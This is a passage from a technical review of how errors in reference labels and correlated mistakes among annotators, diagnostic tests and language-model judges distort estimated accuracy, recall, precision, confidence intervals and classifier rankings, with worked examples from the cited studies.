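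Keddie and colleagues repeated the simulation 1,000 times and recorded coverage, the share of runs in which a model's 95% interval contained the true value. Coverage should be about 95%.

| Model fitted | Coverage, culture's specificity | Coverage, blood tests' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 8.3% | 80.4% |
| Shared errors among the infected | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| Culture treated as perfect | 0% | 89.1% |

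The independence model did worst on the culture, the one test that shared no mistakes with the others, just as it would for annotator 3. When all four blood tests miss an infected patient, the model tends to classify the patient as healthy, so a correct positive from the culture counts as a false positive.

Treating the culture as perfect was even worse. Culture misses about a third of infections, so the model that assumed it was perfect counted many of the blood tests' correct positives as false alarms and underestimated the tests' specificity by 10 to 20 percentage points. Keddie and colleagues conclude that wrongly assuming independence is much better than wrongly assuming that one test is perfect.

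*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) covered 504 combinations of sample size, disease prevalence, test accuracy and strength of dependence. Of the four tests, tests 1 and 2 shared mistakes among diseased patients. The independence model overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and by nearly 40 points in the worst cases. It also tended to underestimate the specificity of tests 3 and 4.

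The 95% intervals for the two sensitivities contained the true values only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients, this fell to about 5%, because more data narrows the interval around the wrong number. The simulations used high correlations (0.5 or 0.9), so these figures apply to serious cases rather than typical ones.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Language models have more in common than most groups of people. They share pretraining data, model families and post-training methods (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effect of this overlap on a panel of nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven families. In the main task, the models read 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI data set and decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.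 One hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority answer was the reference.

Kohli converted the overlap in errors into a number of effective votes, using a formula that Leslie Kish devised for surveys. Interviewing nine members of one family tells a pollster less than interviewing nine strangers, and the formula estimates how much less. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of $r$,

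$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

The judges' average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Five judges would already be worth 1.96. At this correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Unanimous answers were also less reliable than they would have been if the judges had made independent mistakes. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong for 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that the error rate would be about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

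Dawid-Skene didn't help much. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MNLI and three other datasets. The last column shows how well majority vote would do if judges with the same error rates voted independently.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best single judge | Majority vote, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI (similar sentence pairs) | 77.7 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
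| AlphaNLI (the more plausible of two hypotheses) | 88.7 | 89.5 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench (the better of two responses) | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

On MNLI, Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than majority vote, probably because it gave extra weight to judges who shared the same mistakes. Weighting the judges by their actual accuracy raised the score only to 72.2%. Picking the best judge would have been better on three of the four tasks, but that also requires an answer key.

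Ambiguous questions may account for some of the shared "mistakes" on MNLI, but they can't be the main explanation. If people split 52 to 48 and all nine judges side with the minority, Kohli's method records nine shared errors, even though the minority answer may be reasonable. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 votes on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

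Difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the overlap either. Kohli sorted the pairs into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors within the groups. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. However, three groups are a crude measure of difficulty, and what is hard for people may not be hard for language models.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Newer models have replaced most of these judges, so the exact figures may not apply to current panels.

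Kohli recommends reporting the number of effective votes for any panel, and treating the results with caution if that number is less than half the number of judges. But the calculation requires knowing which answers are wrong, so it works only on tasks with an answer key. For other tasks, evaluators would have to detect shared mistakes from the votes alone.

### Looking for dependence in the votes

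Shared mistakes sometimes lead to impossible estimates. Suppose annotator 1 shares mistakes with both annotator 2 and annotator 3, and agrees with each of them on 83% of items, while annotators 2 and 3 agree with each other on 68%. The formula gives annotator 1 a $b$ of 1.1, which means an accuracy of 105%. Corrada-Emmanuel uses impossible estimates to reject trios of classifiers that are too strongly correlated. The estimates from the remaining trios were sometimes within 1% of the truth, but even small correlations remained a problem.

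*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) describes a much more sensitive test. The share of positive items in a finite sample is always a ratio of whole numbers, such as 412 out of 1,000. If the exact solution for three classifiers contains a square root that doesn't simplify to such a ratio, their errors on that sample can't be independent. But this test is too sensitive to be useful on its own, because real samples nearly always contain some correlation, if only by chance. It also can't show whether the correlation is large enough to matter.

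With four annotators, there are four ways to choose three of them, and Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues suggest comparing the answers. They conjecture that if all four trios give the same estimates, the errors are independent. Suppose annotator 4 is also right 80% of the time and errs independently. The trio of annotators 1, 3 and 4 puts annotator 1's accuracy at 80%, while the trio of annotators 1, 2 and 3 puts it at 91%. Something is clearly wrong, but the votes don't reveal which pair is responsible:

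| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of annotators 1 and 2 | 80% | 91% |
| Accuracy of annotators 3 and 4 | 80% | 72% |
| Pair that shares mistakes | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Agreement between 1 and 2 | 83% | 83% |
| Agreement between 3 and 4 | 68% | 68% |
| Agreement within every other pair | 68% | 68% |

In explanation B, annotators 3 and 4 would agree on only 60% of items if they erred independently, so their 68% agreement is a sign of shared mistakes. In explanation A, independent errors would produce 68% agreement. If the two classes are equally common, both explanations predict the same share of items for each of the 16 voting patterns, so collecting more items can't settle which is true.

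This helps to explain a strange result in the 2024 simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues. They fitted the independence model and then checked each pair of tests for correlation that the model did not predict, which is a common way to find dependent tests. The check flagged tests 1 and 2, which shared mistakes, in only 12.1% of the data sets, but flagged tests 3 and 4, which were independent, in 64.9%.

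In one example, all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Independent tests would agree on 82% of patients, but shared mistakes raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87%. The fitted model predicted 86% for this pair because it overestimated the accuracy of both tests. To keep the other agreement rates right, it had to underestimate the accuracy of tests 3 and 4, and it predicted that they would agree on 79% of patients. They actually agreed on 82%, so tests 3 and 4 looked like the dependent pair instead of tests 1 and 2.

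The check worked properly when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2, because the independent pair then agreed most and the model fitted their agreement instead. Stronger dependence made the check worse, and it found the right pair in 15.3% of data sets when the correlation was 0.5 but only 9.2% when it was 0.9.

The same check was more successful at detecting a poor fit than at naming the pair. It found a problem somewhere in 74.3% of data sets, but about a quarter still passed. Other methods exist for larger groups. For example, *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) introduced ways to detect strongly dependent classifiers without labels and to re-estimate their accuracies.

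### Models that allow for shared mistakes

If it is already known which annotators are likely to share mistakes, the most direct way to model this is to add a covariance term. Two annotators with sensitivities $s_1$ and $s_2$ then both detect a positive case with probability $s_1s_2$ plus the covariance, which must be estimated from the data. These are called fixed-effect models, and they need awkward constraints to keep every probability between 0 and 1.

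A latent-trait model gives each patient a hidden characteristic $z_i$, such as the amount of bacteria in the body, which affects several tests at once:

$$P(\text{test } j \text{ positive for patient } i \mid \text{true class } d)=\Phi(\alpha_{jd}+\beta_{jd}\,z_i)$$

Here $\Phi$ turns any number into a probability, and $\beta_{jd}$ determines how strongly test $j$ responds to the characteristic. If every $\beta$ is zero, the model reduces to Dawid-Skene. The characteristic resembles item difficulty in GLAD, but difficulty can only lower a competent annotator's accuracy toward chance, while the characteristic can lower a test's accuracy below chance.

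Log-linear models instead add a term for each pair of tests. If $y_j$ is 1 when test $j$ is positive and 0 otherwise, then

$$\log P(\text{results } y \mid \text{true class } d)=\text{constant}+\sum_j\lambda_{jd}\,y_j+\sum_{j<l}\lambda_{jld}\,y_jy_l$$

The pair term $\lambda_{jld}$ is zero if tests $j$ and $l$ don't share mistakes. For annotators 1 and 2 in the earlier example, it would be 2.4.

Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested log-linear models on simulated data that imitated real studies of HIV, visceral leishmaniasis and childhood tuberculosis, plus a harder case based on the melioidosis simulation. When the models included the right pairs of dependent tests, the estimates were much less biased than under independence, and coverage was generally closer to 95%. On the simulated HIV data, however,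 both models gave unbiased estimates even though the independence model fitted badly, so a poor fit doesn't always mean that the accuracy estimates are wrong.

The log-linear model needed a lot of data even when the data came from that same model. With 2,000 simulated children, it overestimated the sensitivity of two tuberculosis tests by about 7 percentage points each. The bias shrank substantially with 5,000 children. When the data came from a latent-trait model instead, the log-linear model was off by 10 to 11 points for the same two tests. On one data set, the log-linear model took 1.3 seconds to fit, while a latent-trait model took 51 minutes.

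Okkaoglu and colleagues also tried including a term for every pair of tests, with priors that pull unneeded terms towards zero. When only diseased patients could have shared errors, this worked about as well as knowing the right pairs. It failed with five tests and shared errors in both classes. Only 78% of those fits converged, and with 2,000 patients they identified just 13% to 15% of the true pairs. The model has 31 unknowns in this case (ten error rates, the prevalence and 20 pair terms), and five tests provide only 31 independent numbers from which to estimate them.

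With three tests the shortage is worse, because the independence model already uses all seven numbers. Schoneberg and colleagues alternated between estimating the accuracies with the dependence terms held fixed and estimating the dependence terms with the accuracies held fixed, until the estimates stopped changing. In a simulation with two highly dependent tests, the independence model was off by up to 20 percentage points. The alternating method stayed within 8 points if it started from roughly correct values.

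When the model started from poor values, it gave wrong answers. Every answer within a scenario had the same likelihood, so the starting values, not the data, determined which one the model gave. A Bayesian version, which expressed those starting guesses as prior distributions, failed in much the same way when the guesses were poor.

In real data, the estimates can depend heavily on the choice of structure. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed the results of five melioidosis tests on 320 patients in Thailand, assuming throughout that the culture test gave no false positives. The table gives two of their estimates.

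| Assumption about the blood tests | Culture's sensitivity | Specificity of one blood test (ELISA) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 61% | 97% |
| Shared errors among the infected | 60% | 97% |
| Shared errors among the uninfected | 74% | 88% |
| Shared errors in both groups | 67% | 95% |

Here the data did help in choosing between the models. All five tests were positive for 69 patients, but the independence model predicted only 49. The model with shared errors in both groups predicted best, although the two models with shared errors in one group were close behind. The intervals were also wide, running from 57% to 79% for the culture's sensitivity under the best model. Nobody knows the true sensitivity, so nobody can check which estimate was closest. In *Diagnostic accuracy in the presence of an imperfect reference standard* (2016), Asselineau, Perez and colleagues give a similar warning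 about tests for Campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, and add that researchers rarely evaluate these models thoroughly.

### Shared biases in language-model judges

Researchers can know from biology that two medical tests detect the same antibody, but nobody has equivalent knowledge about language models. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to use the judges' scores to infer how their errors are related. They assume that each score reflects both the true quality of a response and hidden influences that affect several judges, such as a preference for long answers.

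CARE first separates the correlations between judges into direct links between a few pairs and broad patterns that affect many judges. For yes-or-no judgments, it then uses the direct links to sort the judges into three groups whose errors are independent once the quality and the hidden influence are fixed. As in the spectral method for starting EM, it uses a three-way table of the groups' scores to estimate how the judges respond to each combination of quality and hidden influence, such as a good short answer or a bad long one.

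The method still has to identify which hidden pattern is quality and which is bias. By default, it assumes quality is the strongest pattern the judges share. This is reasonable if the judges are mostly competent, but if length affected all their scores more than quality did, CARE would measure length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is doubtful. On 12 public benchmarks, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining scores.

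Kohli doubts that such methods can help much with a panel like the nine judges, because the strongest correlations are between judges from different model families and no method can extract three votes' worth of information from two. But Kohli didn't test CARE. The effective number of votes depends only on the average correlation, so a method that uses the pattern of correlations might still help.

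Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that the pattern of agreement among judges can help identify the class. Their models have the same form as the log-linear ones, with a term for each pair of judges. If the pair terms are the same in both classes, they cancel, and the best rule is still a weighted vote, though with different weights. If they differ, the pattern of agreement also provides evidence about the class.

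In an extreme example, every judge answers "positive" half the time in both classes, so a single vote gives no information about an item's class. But the judges tend to vote together on true positives and split on true negatives. A model that assumes the judges vote independently can't use these votes to tell the classes apart. A rule that labels an item positive whenever the vote is lopsided, in either direction, gets almost every item right if there are enough judges.

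In a second example, closer to ordinary practice, each judge is better than chance, but most of them give the wrong answer on the same fixed share of the positive items. Under the independence model, this agreement counts as overwhelming evidence, so the model's error rate never falls to zero, however many judges vote. Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested their method with six language-model judges on relevance, toxicity and summary quality, where it did better than majority vote and Dawid-Skene.

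## How errors in the reference change one classifier's score

Every aggregation method leaves some wrong labels in the reference, even those that allow for shared mistakes. The effect of these labels on a classifier's score depends on how often the classifier is wrong, how often the reference is wrong, and how often both are wrong about the same item.

### Apparent error

On a two-class task, a system disagrees with the reference when one of them is right and the other is wrong. If both are wrong, they agree, because there is only one wrong answer to give, and the item counts in the system's favour. Write $s$ for the system's true error rate, $r$ for the reference's error rate and $b$ for the share of items on which both are wrong. The system alone is wrong on a share $s-b$ of the items, and the reference alone on $r-b$. The apparent error $a$ is the sum of the two:

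$$a=s+r-2b$$

The X-ray system in the opening example gave 15 wrong answers in 100 and repeated all four of the reference's wrong labels. Its apparent error is therefore 15 + 4 − (2 × 4) = 11%, which corresponds to the 89 matches counted in that example.

If the system and the reference err independently, $b$ is $s$ times $r$, and

$$a=s+r-2sr=r+(1-2r)\,s$$

Without any knowledge of the dependence, we can only say that $b$ lies between zero and the smaller of $s$ and $r$ (provided that $s$ and $r$ add up to no more than 1). Therefore

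$$|s-r|\;\le\; a\;\le\; s+r$$

These limits matter most when the classifier is very good. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that people sorting email into spam and legitimate mail get 3% to 7% of messages wrong, while the best filters get less than 1% wrong. Suppose that 6% of the labels are wrong and a filter's true error is 0.5%. Its apparent error is 5.5% if all its mistakes coincide with wrong labels, 6.5% if none do, and 6.44% if the errors are independent. Nearly all of that apparent error comes from the labels. A filter with twice the true error, 1%, could have an apparent error anywhere from 5% to 7%, so the worse filter might get the better score.

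An evaluator usually has the opposite problem, because they know the apparent error and want the true one. Rearranging the limits gives

$$|a-r|\;\le\; s\;\le\; a+r$$

When the apparent error is larger than the reference's error, this range is $2r$ wide. For example, the best classifier on DAiSEE, the webcam dataset described earlier, scored 57.9% on engagement. If 30% of the engagement labels are wrong, as the comparison with the psychologists' labels suggests, the classifier's true accuracy could be anywhere from 28% to 88%.

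The limits hold for any number of classes, but the identity itself changes. With more than two classes, the system and the reference can both be wrong and still disagree, so fewer of their joint errors count in the system's favour. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives a formula for $K$ classes when a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the wrong classes:

$$a=r+\left(1-\frac{K}{K-1}\,r\right)s+\frac{K}{K-1}\,C$$

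Here $C$ is the covariance, across items, between the chance that the system is right and the chance that the label is wrong. It is zero if every label is equally likely to be wrong. If wrong labels are more common on items the system is more likely to get wrong, $C$ is negative, which lowers the apparent error.

### Systems that are better than their reference

A perfect system has $s=0$, so its apparent error is $r$. Under independence, if fewer than half the reference labels are wrong, any other system on a two-class task has a higher apparent error. No system can then score above the reference's accuracy, and a system more accurate than the reference looks less accurate than the reference.

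Lehner (2014), in *Testing the accuracy of automated classification systems using only expert ratings*, objects that scoring a system by its agreement with experts assumes the experts are more accurate. Research on complex judgments has often found that simple algorithms are more accurate than human experts. Lehner's simulations include tasks with five classes and experts who are right 60% of the time. If one such expert supplied the reference, a system that was right 90% of the time would match it on only 55% of items, and a perfect system on 60%.

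Cormack and Kołcz seem to have found an email filter that was more accurate than the labels used to score it. They had three sets of labels for 80,476 emails, one from the organisers of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) and two from web volunteers. Their best filter disagreed with the organisers' labels on about 1.8% of messages, and ordinary scoring counts all of these as the filter's mistakes. But when they used one set of volunteer labels to settle the disagreements, those labels agreed with the filter significantly more often than with the organisers. The volunteers were less accurate than the organisers overall, but a third opinion only has to be independent and better than chance to show which side is right more often.

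A score above the reference's accuracy is therefore suspicious, because it requires $b$ to be larger than $s/2$, meaning that more than half of the system's mistakes coincide with wrong labels. *TamilEOT* (2026), a data set for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, comes with a warning that its labels are about 97.1% accurate, so a measured accuracy much above that would mean agreeing with the labellers' errors. The best model scored 86.13%. By the limits above, its true accuracy is between 83.2% and 89.0% if the 97.1% figure is right, but that figure is an estimate from one listener's check of 197 clips.

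### Shared mistakes that raise a score

A system looks better than it is when $a < s$, which happens when $b > r/2$. This means the system must repeat more than half of the reference's mistakes, and the X-ray system repeated all of them.

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) gives an extreme example. The classifier labels half of the items in each class correctly, which is no better than a coin toss, and the reference mislabels 30% of the items. If the classifier repeats all of the reference's mistakes, its apparent error is 50 + 30 − 60 = 20%, so it appears to be 80% accurate. An actual coin toss would match the reference only half the time, because its errors would be independent of the reference's. To repeat the reference's mistakes, the classifier would have to have learned them or be working from the same misleading evidence.

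In practice, errors in the reference labels can be shared with the classifier or independent of its errors. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (Foody, 2024) discusses maps that software makes from satellite images. The reference labels often come from people who look at sharper images of the same places, so whatever is hard to see from above can mislead both the people and the software. Labels from site visits are more likely to have errors that are independent of the software's.

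If the same annotators label the training and test items, a classifier can also learn their habitual mistakes and get credit for repeating them. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a classifier whose training and test labels came from the same generator. On a mixed set of 224 test items, it scored 90.2% against the generator's labels and 89.6% against an independent labeller's. On 78 items about urgency, the scores were 91.3% and 90.1%. Both gaps are in the expected direction, but each amounts to about one item, and they could also arise because the independent labeller made more mistakes.

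The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Reference errors that are independent of the classifier's errors make any classifier that beats a coin toss look worse than it is. Errors that the reference and the classifier share make it look better, and the two effects can cancel out. When a published score comes with no information about this dependence, correcting it upwards for label noise is as risky as taking it at face value.

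### Recall, specificity and precision

Errors in the reference can change other measures much more than they change accuracy. In the 2023 paper, Foody works through an example with 1,000 items, 100 of them positive. The system has a sensitivity (recall) and specificity of 80%, and the reference has 90% for both.

When the errors are independent, the reference labels 90 of the 100 truly positive items and 90 of the 900 truly negative items as positive, so half of its 180 positive labels are wrong. The system labels as positive 72 of the 90 items the reference got right and 18 of the 90 it got wrong. It therefore matches 90 of the 180 positive labels, and its apparent recall is 50%. The last column of the table shows the results if the system repeats all of the reference's errors.

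| Measure | True value | Apparent, independent errors | Apparent, system repeats all reference errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 74% | 90% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| Specificity | 80% | 79% | 89% |
| Precision | 31% | 35% | 65% |

For independent errors, each apparent measure is a weighted average. Let $w$ be the reference's precision, the share of its positive labels that are correct. Then

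$$\text{apparent recall}=w\cdot\text{sens}_S+(1-w)(1-\text{spec}_S)$$

where the subscript $S$ marks the system. The system detects the true positives at the rate given by its sensitivity. On the false ones, it matches the reference only by raising a false alarm. In the example, $w$ is 0.5, and the average of 80% and 20% is 50%. Specificity has a similar formula, with the share of negative labels that are correct in place of $w$. That share is 810 out of 820 here, so specificity barely changes.

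Precision works the other way round, because it depends on what the reference says about the items the system calls positive. If $u$ is the system's true precision, and the subscript $R$ marks the reference,

$$\text{apparent precision}=u\cdot\text{sens}_R+(1-u)(1-\text{spec}_R)$$

When the reference is equally accurate on both classes, its errors move measured precision towards 50%. For example, a true precision of 31% is measured as 35%, even though the reference's errors are independent of the classifier's.

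Textbooks often recommend recall and specificity because they don't depend on how common the positive class is. Foody shows that this holds only with a perfect reference. With an imperfect one, measured recall depends on $w$, which depends on the class prior. The same system, scored against the same reference, would have a measured recall of 50% where one item in ten is positive and 74% where half are. A hospital that compared the two figures might wrongly conclude that the system works badly on its patients.

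As the positive class becomes rarer, $w$ shrinks towards zero and apparent recall approaches the classifier's false alarm rate. In the 2024 article on maps, Foody simulated a classifier that labelled about 85% of each class correctly and a reference that labelled about 86% correctly. For very rare classes, the classifier's apparent recall fell to 15%. Even with a reference that is 95% accurate on each class, the formula gives the same classifier an apparent recall of 26% when 1% of cases are positive. Guidelines for mapping land cover advise using a reference that is more accurate than the classifier, but Foody points out that this doesn't remove the bias. *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data* found that a 10% error in the reference lowered apparent recall by 18.5% when the errors were independent and raised it by 12.3% when they were correlated.

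The rare-class consensus from the earlier example, with three annotators and 2% positives, has a sensitivity of 0.896 and a specificity of 0.993. A perfect classifier run on the same 10,000 items finds all 200 positives. The consensus labels only 179 of these as positive, so the classifier's apparent precision is 179/200, or about 0.90. The consensus has 250 positive labels in total, so the classifier's apparent recall is 179/250, or about 0.72. A perfect classifier's apparent precision always equals the reference's sensitivity, and its apparent recall equals the reference's precision.

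The classifier's apparent F1 is 0.80, although its apparent accuracy is 99.1%. It misses no positives, but a reader who saw only its apparent recall would probably conclude that it misses more than a quarter of them. The 71 items counted as misses are negatives that the annotators wrongly labeled positive.

### Judges that mark answers right or wrong

Language models that grade other systems' answers usually give a verdict on each answer instead of a class label. The arithmetic is almost the same. Let $\theta$ be the share of answers that are really correct, $q_1$ the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it fails. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the expected score as

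$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)=(1-q_0)+(q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta$$

If a judge fails 10% of correct answers and passes 30% of wrong ones, a system with a true accuracy of 90% scores 84%, and a system with a true accuracy of 50% scores 60%. The judge overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones, because strong systems produce few wrong answers that it could pass by mistake.

An imperfect judge can still give an unbiased raw score, because its two kinds of error can cancel. For this judge, they cancel at a true accuracy of 75%, but an evaluator who doesn't know the true accuracy can't tell whether they have. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, states that the raw score is unbiased only when the judge is perfect, which is slightly too strong.

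When true accuracy rises, the score rises by that amount multiplied by $q_0+q_1-1$, a factor known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are correct. Fiedler estimated J for Mistral Large judging answers by Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The estimate was 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology, though the biology estimate is uncertain and its interval includes zero. With a J of 0.09, a ten-point rise in true accuracy would raise the score by less than one point.

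### Confidence intervals and larger test sets

Published scores often come with a confidence interval. For an apparent error $a$ measured on $n$ items, the usual 95% interval is approximately

$$a\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The formula for the interval accounts for chance in which items were chosen for the test set, but it doesn't include the reference's error rate. The interval therefore describes how often the classifier would match similar labels on more items, not how often it would be correct. Resampling the test items, another common way to get an interval, also fails to account for reference errors, because a mislabeled item keeps its wrong label every time it is drawn.

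With independent errors, the spam filter with a true error of 0.5% has an expected apparent error of 6.44%. A typical interval would run from 4.9% to 8.0% on 1,000 messages and from 6.39% to 6.49% on a million. Neither contains 0.5%, and the larger test set only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Chen and colleagues' formula for a judge's expected score also has no term for the number of items, so having the judge mark more answers doesn't change the bias.

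The same problem occurs with the real filters. Cormack and Kołcz's best filter had an error of 6.76% (interval 6.61% to 6.91%) when scored against the volunteers' labels, and 1.82% (interval 1.71% to 1.93%) when scored against the organisers' labels. Each interval is valid for error against its own set of labels, but at most one can contain the filter's true error. From these results, Cormack and Kołcz could say only that the true error was probably between about 0.9% and 3.6%.

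For small test sets, sampling error may still matter more than reference error. If a system has a true error of 15% and the reference has an independent error of 4%, the expected apparent error is 17.8%, which is 2.8 points too high. The margin of a 95% confidence interval is wider than that until the test set reaches about 700 items. Beyond that point, money would probably be better spent on checking existing labels than on adding items.

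A sound confidence interval must also include uncertainty about the reference. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls for intervals that include sampling error from both the test set and the human-labelled items used to estimate the judge's error rates.

### How many noisy items equal one clean item

More test items help if the labels' error rate is known. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) asked how many items with unreliable labels are as useful as one with a perfect label. They assumed that the labeller's error rate is known and that the labeller and the classifier err independently.

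Under those assumptions, an evaluator can solve the independent formula for $s$, a correction with its own difficulties. The result is right on average but less precise than a clean test of the same size. Matching the precision of one clean item takes

$$1+\frac{r(1-r)}{(1-2r)^2\,s(1-s)}$$

noisy items. This follows from comparing the variances of the two estimates.

| True error of the system | 5% of labels wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
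|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| 1% | 6.9 | 15.2 | 45.9 |

Lam and Stork describe the number of noisily labeled examples needed to replace each clean one as surprisingly low for realistic error rates, and this is true for ordinary classifiers. If a specialist's label costs ten times as much as a crowd worker's, and the crowd worker is wrong 10% of the time, the cheap labels are the better way to test a system with a 10% error rate. Cheap labels are a poor way to test a very accurate system such as the spam filter with a 0.5% error rate, which would need about 16 messages with 6% label error to replace each clean one.

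Both assumptions are hard to satisfy with consensus labels. Lam and Stork derived upper and lower bounds for the case where the errors are not independent, but adding more items cannot fully close the gap between such bounds. A small mistake about the labeller's error rate can also change the estimate a lot. If 6% of the spam labels are wrong but the evaluator assumes 5%, the filter's estimated error is 1.6% instead of 0.5%. If the evaluator assumes 7%, the estimate is below zero.

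## When a ranking of classifiers survives and when it reverses

Someone choosing between two spam filters will pick the better one as long as it gets the higher score, even if the scores don't reflect either filter's true error. Wrong reference labels can distort both scores without changing which is higher, but they can also give the worse filter the higher score.

### Only the disagreements count

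When systems A and B give the same answer to an item, both match the reference or neither does, so only items on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores, and therefore their order. On a two-class task, exactly one of them is right about each of those items. If $d_A$ is the share of all items on which only A is right, and $d_B$ is the share on which only B is right, then A's true lead is $d_A-d_B$.

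The apparent lead also depends on how accurate the reference is on these items. Let $q_A$ be the share of correct reference labels among the items that only A gets right, and $q_B$ the share among the items that only B gets right. If the reference label is correct on an item that only A gets right, A gains a match. If it is wrong, it coincides with B's answer, and B gains the match instead. A's average gain per item is therefore $q_A-(1-q_A)$, or $2q_A-1$. The same reasoning applies to B, so

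$$\text{apparent lead of A}=(2q_A-1)\,d_A-(2q_B-1)\,d_B$$

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, derive the same result in different notation.

Each wrong label on an item that only A gets right reduces A's lead by two items, because A loses a match and B gains one. In the opening example, four such labels turned A's lead of six X-rays into a deficit of two. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, a lead of one percentage point is ten items, so six such labels are enough to reverse it. A reference with only those six mistakes would be 99.4% accurate.

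With more than two classes, the effect of a wrong reference label is less predictable. The label helps B only if it matches B's answer. The two systems can also give different wrong answers, and the wrong label can then match one of them. The examples below all have two classes.

### When the order survives

If the reference is equally accurate on both groups of items, $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the same number $q$, and the formula becomes

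$$\text{apparent lead of A}=(2q-1)(d_A-d_B)$$

The lead shrinks but keeps its sign if more than half of these labels are correct. If 10% are wrong in each group, a true lead of 3 points appears as 2.4.

Haddad (2022), in *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise*, proves a more general version for systems that rank search results. These systems often learn from clicks, which are an unreliable sign of relevance. If every label has the same chance $\gamma$ of being correct, label noise multiplies the expected difference between two systems by $2\gamma-1$, whether they are compared on accuracy or on the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

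Random errors in the reference labels can reverse a ranking by log loss. Suppose one system always gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999, and 10% of the reference labels are wrong at random. Its log loss is 0.92, almost all of it from the wrong labels, while a system that always gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69. The first system ranks lower, although its accuracy is still far higher.

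Even when the ranking stays the same, a smaller lead is harder to distinguish from chance. The number of items needed to detect it grows by a factor of about $1/(2q-1)^2$, where $q$ is the fraction of labels that are correct. This factor is 1.6 when 90% of the labels are correct, 2.8 at 80% and 6.3 at 70%.

### How a lead becomes a deficit

Suppose that only A is right on 8% of items and only B is right on 5%, so A has a true lead of 3 points. The reference is correct on 65% of the items that only A gets right and on 95% of the items that only B gets right. On a test set of 10,000 items, the expected counts are:

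| Items | Number | Reference agrees with A | Reference agrees with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 800 | 520 | 280 |
| Only B is right | 500 | 25 | 475 |
| Total | 1,300 | 545 | 755 |

B appears to lead by 210 items, or 2.1 points. The formula gives the same result, 0.30 × 0.08 − 0.90 × 0.05 = −0.021.

The reference's overall accuracy would not reveal this. If its labels for the other 8,700 items were all correct, only 305 labels would be wrong and the reference would be 97% accurate. An audit of a random sample would find very few mistakes, and most of the sampled items would not help show which system is better.

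Differences this large between $q_A$ and $q_B$ are plausible when one system is better than the annotators at something. If A can detect faint shadows that radiologists tend to overlook, many of its correct answers will be on items the reference gets wrong. If B learned from the same radiologists' labels, or helped to produce the reference, it will often make their mistakes. To stay ahead at these values of $q_A$ and $q_B$, A would have to be the only correct system on more than three times as many items as B. With the original shares of 8% and 5%, the order reverses whenever $q_A$ falls below about 78%.

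### Reversals without shared mistakes

The ranking can also reverse when the reference's errors are independent of each classifier's errors given the true class, as long as the reference is less accurate on one class than on the other.

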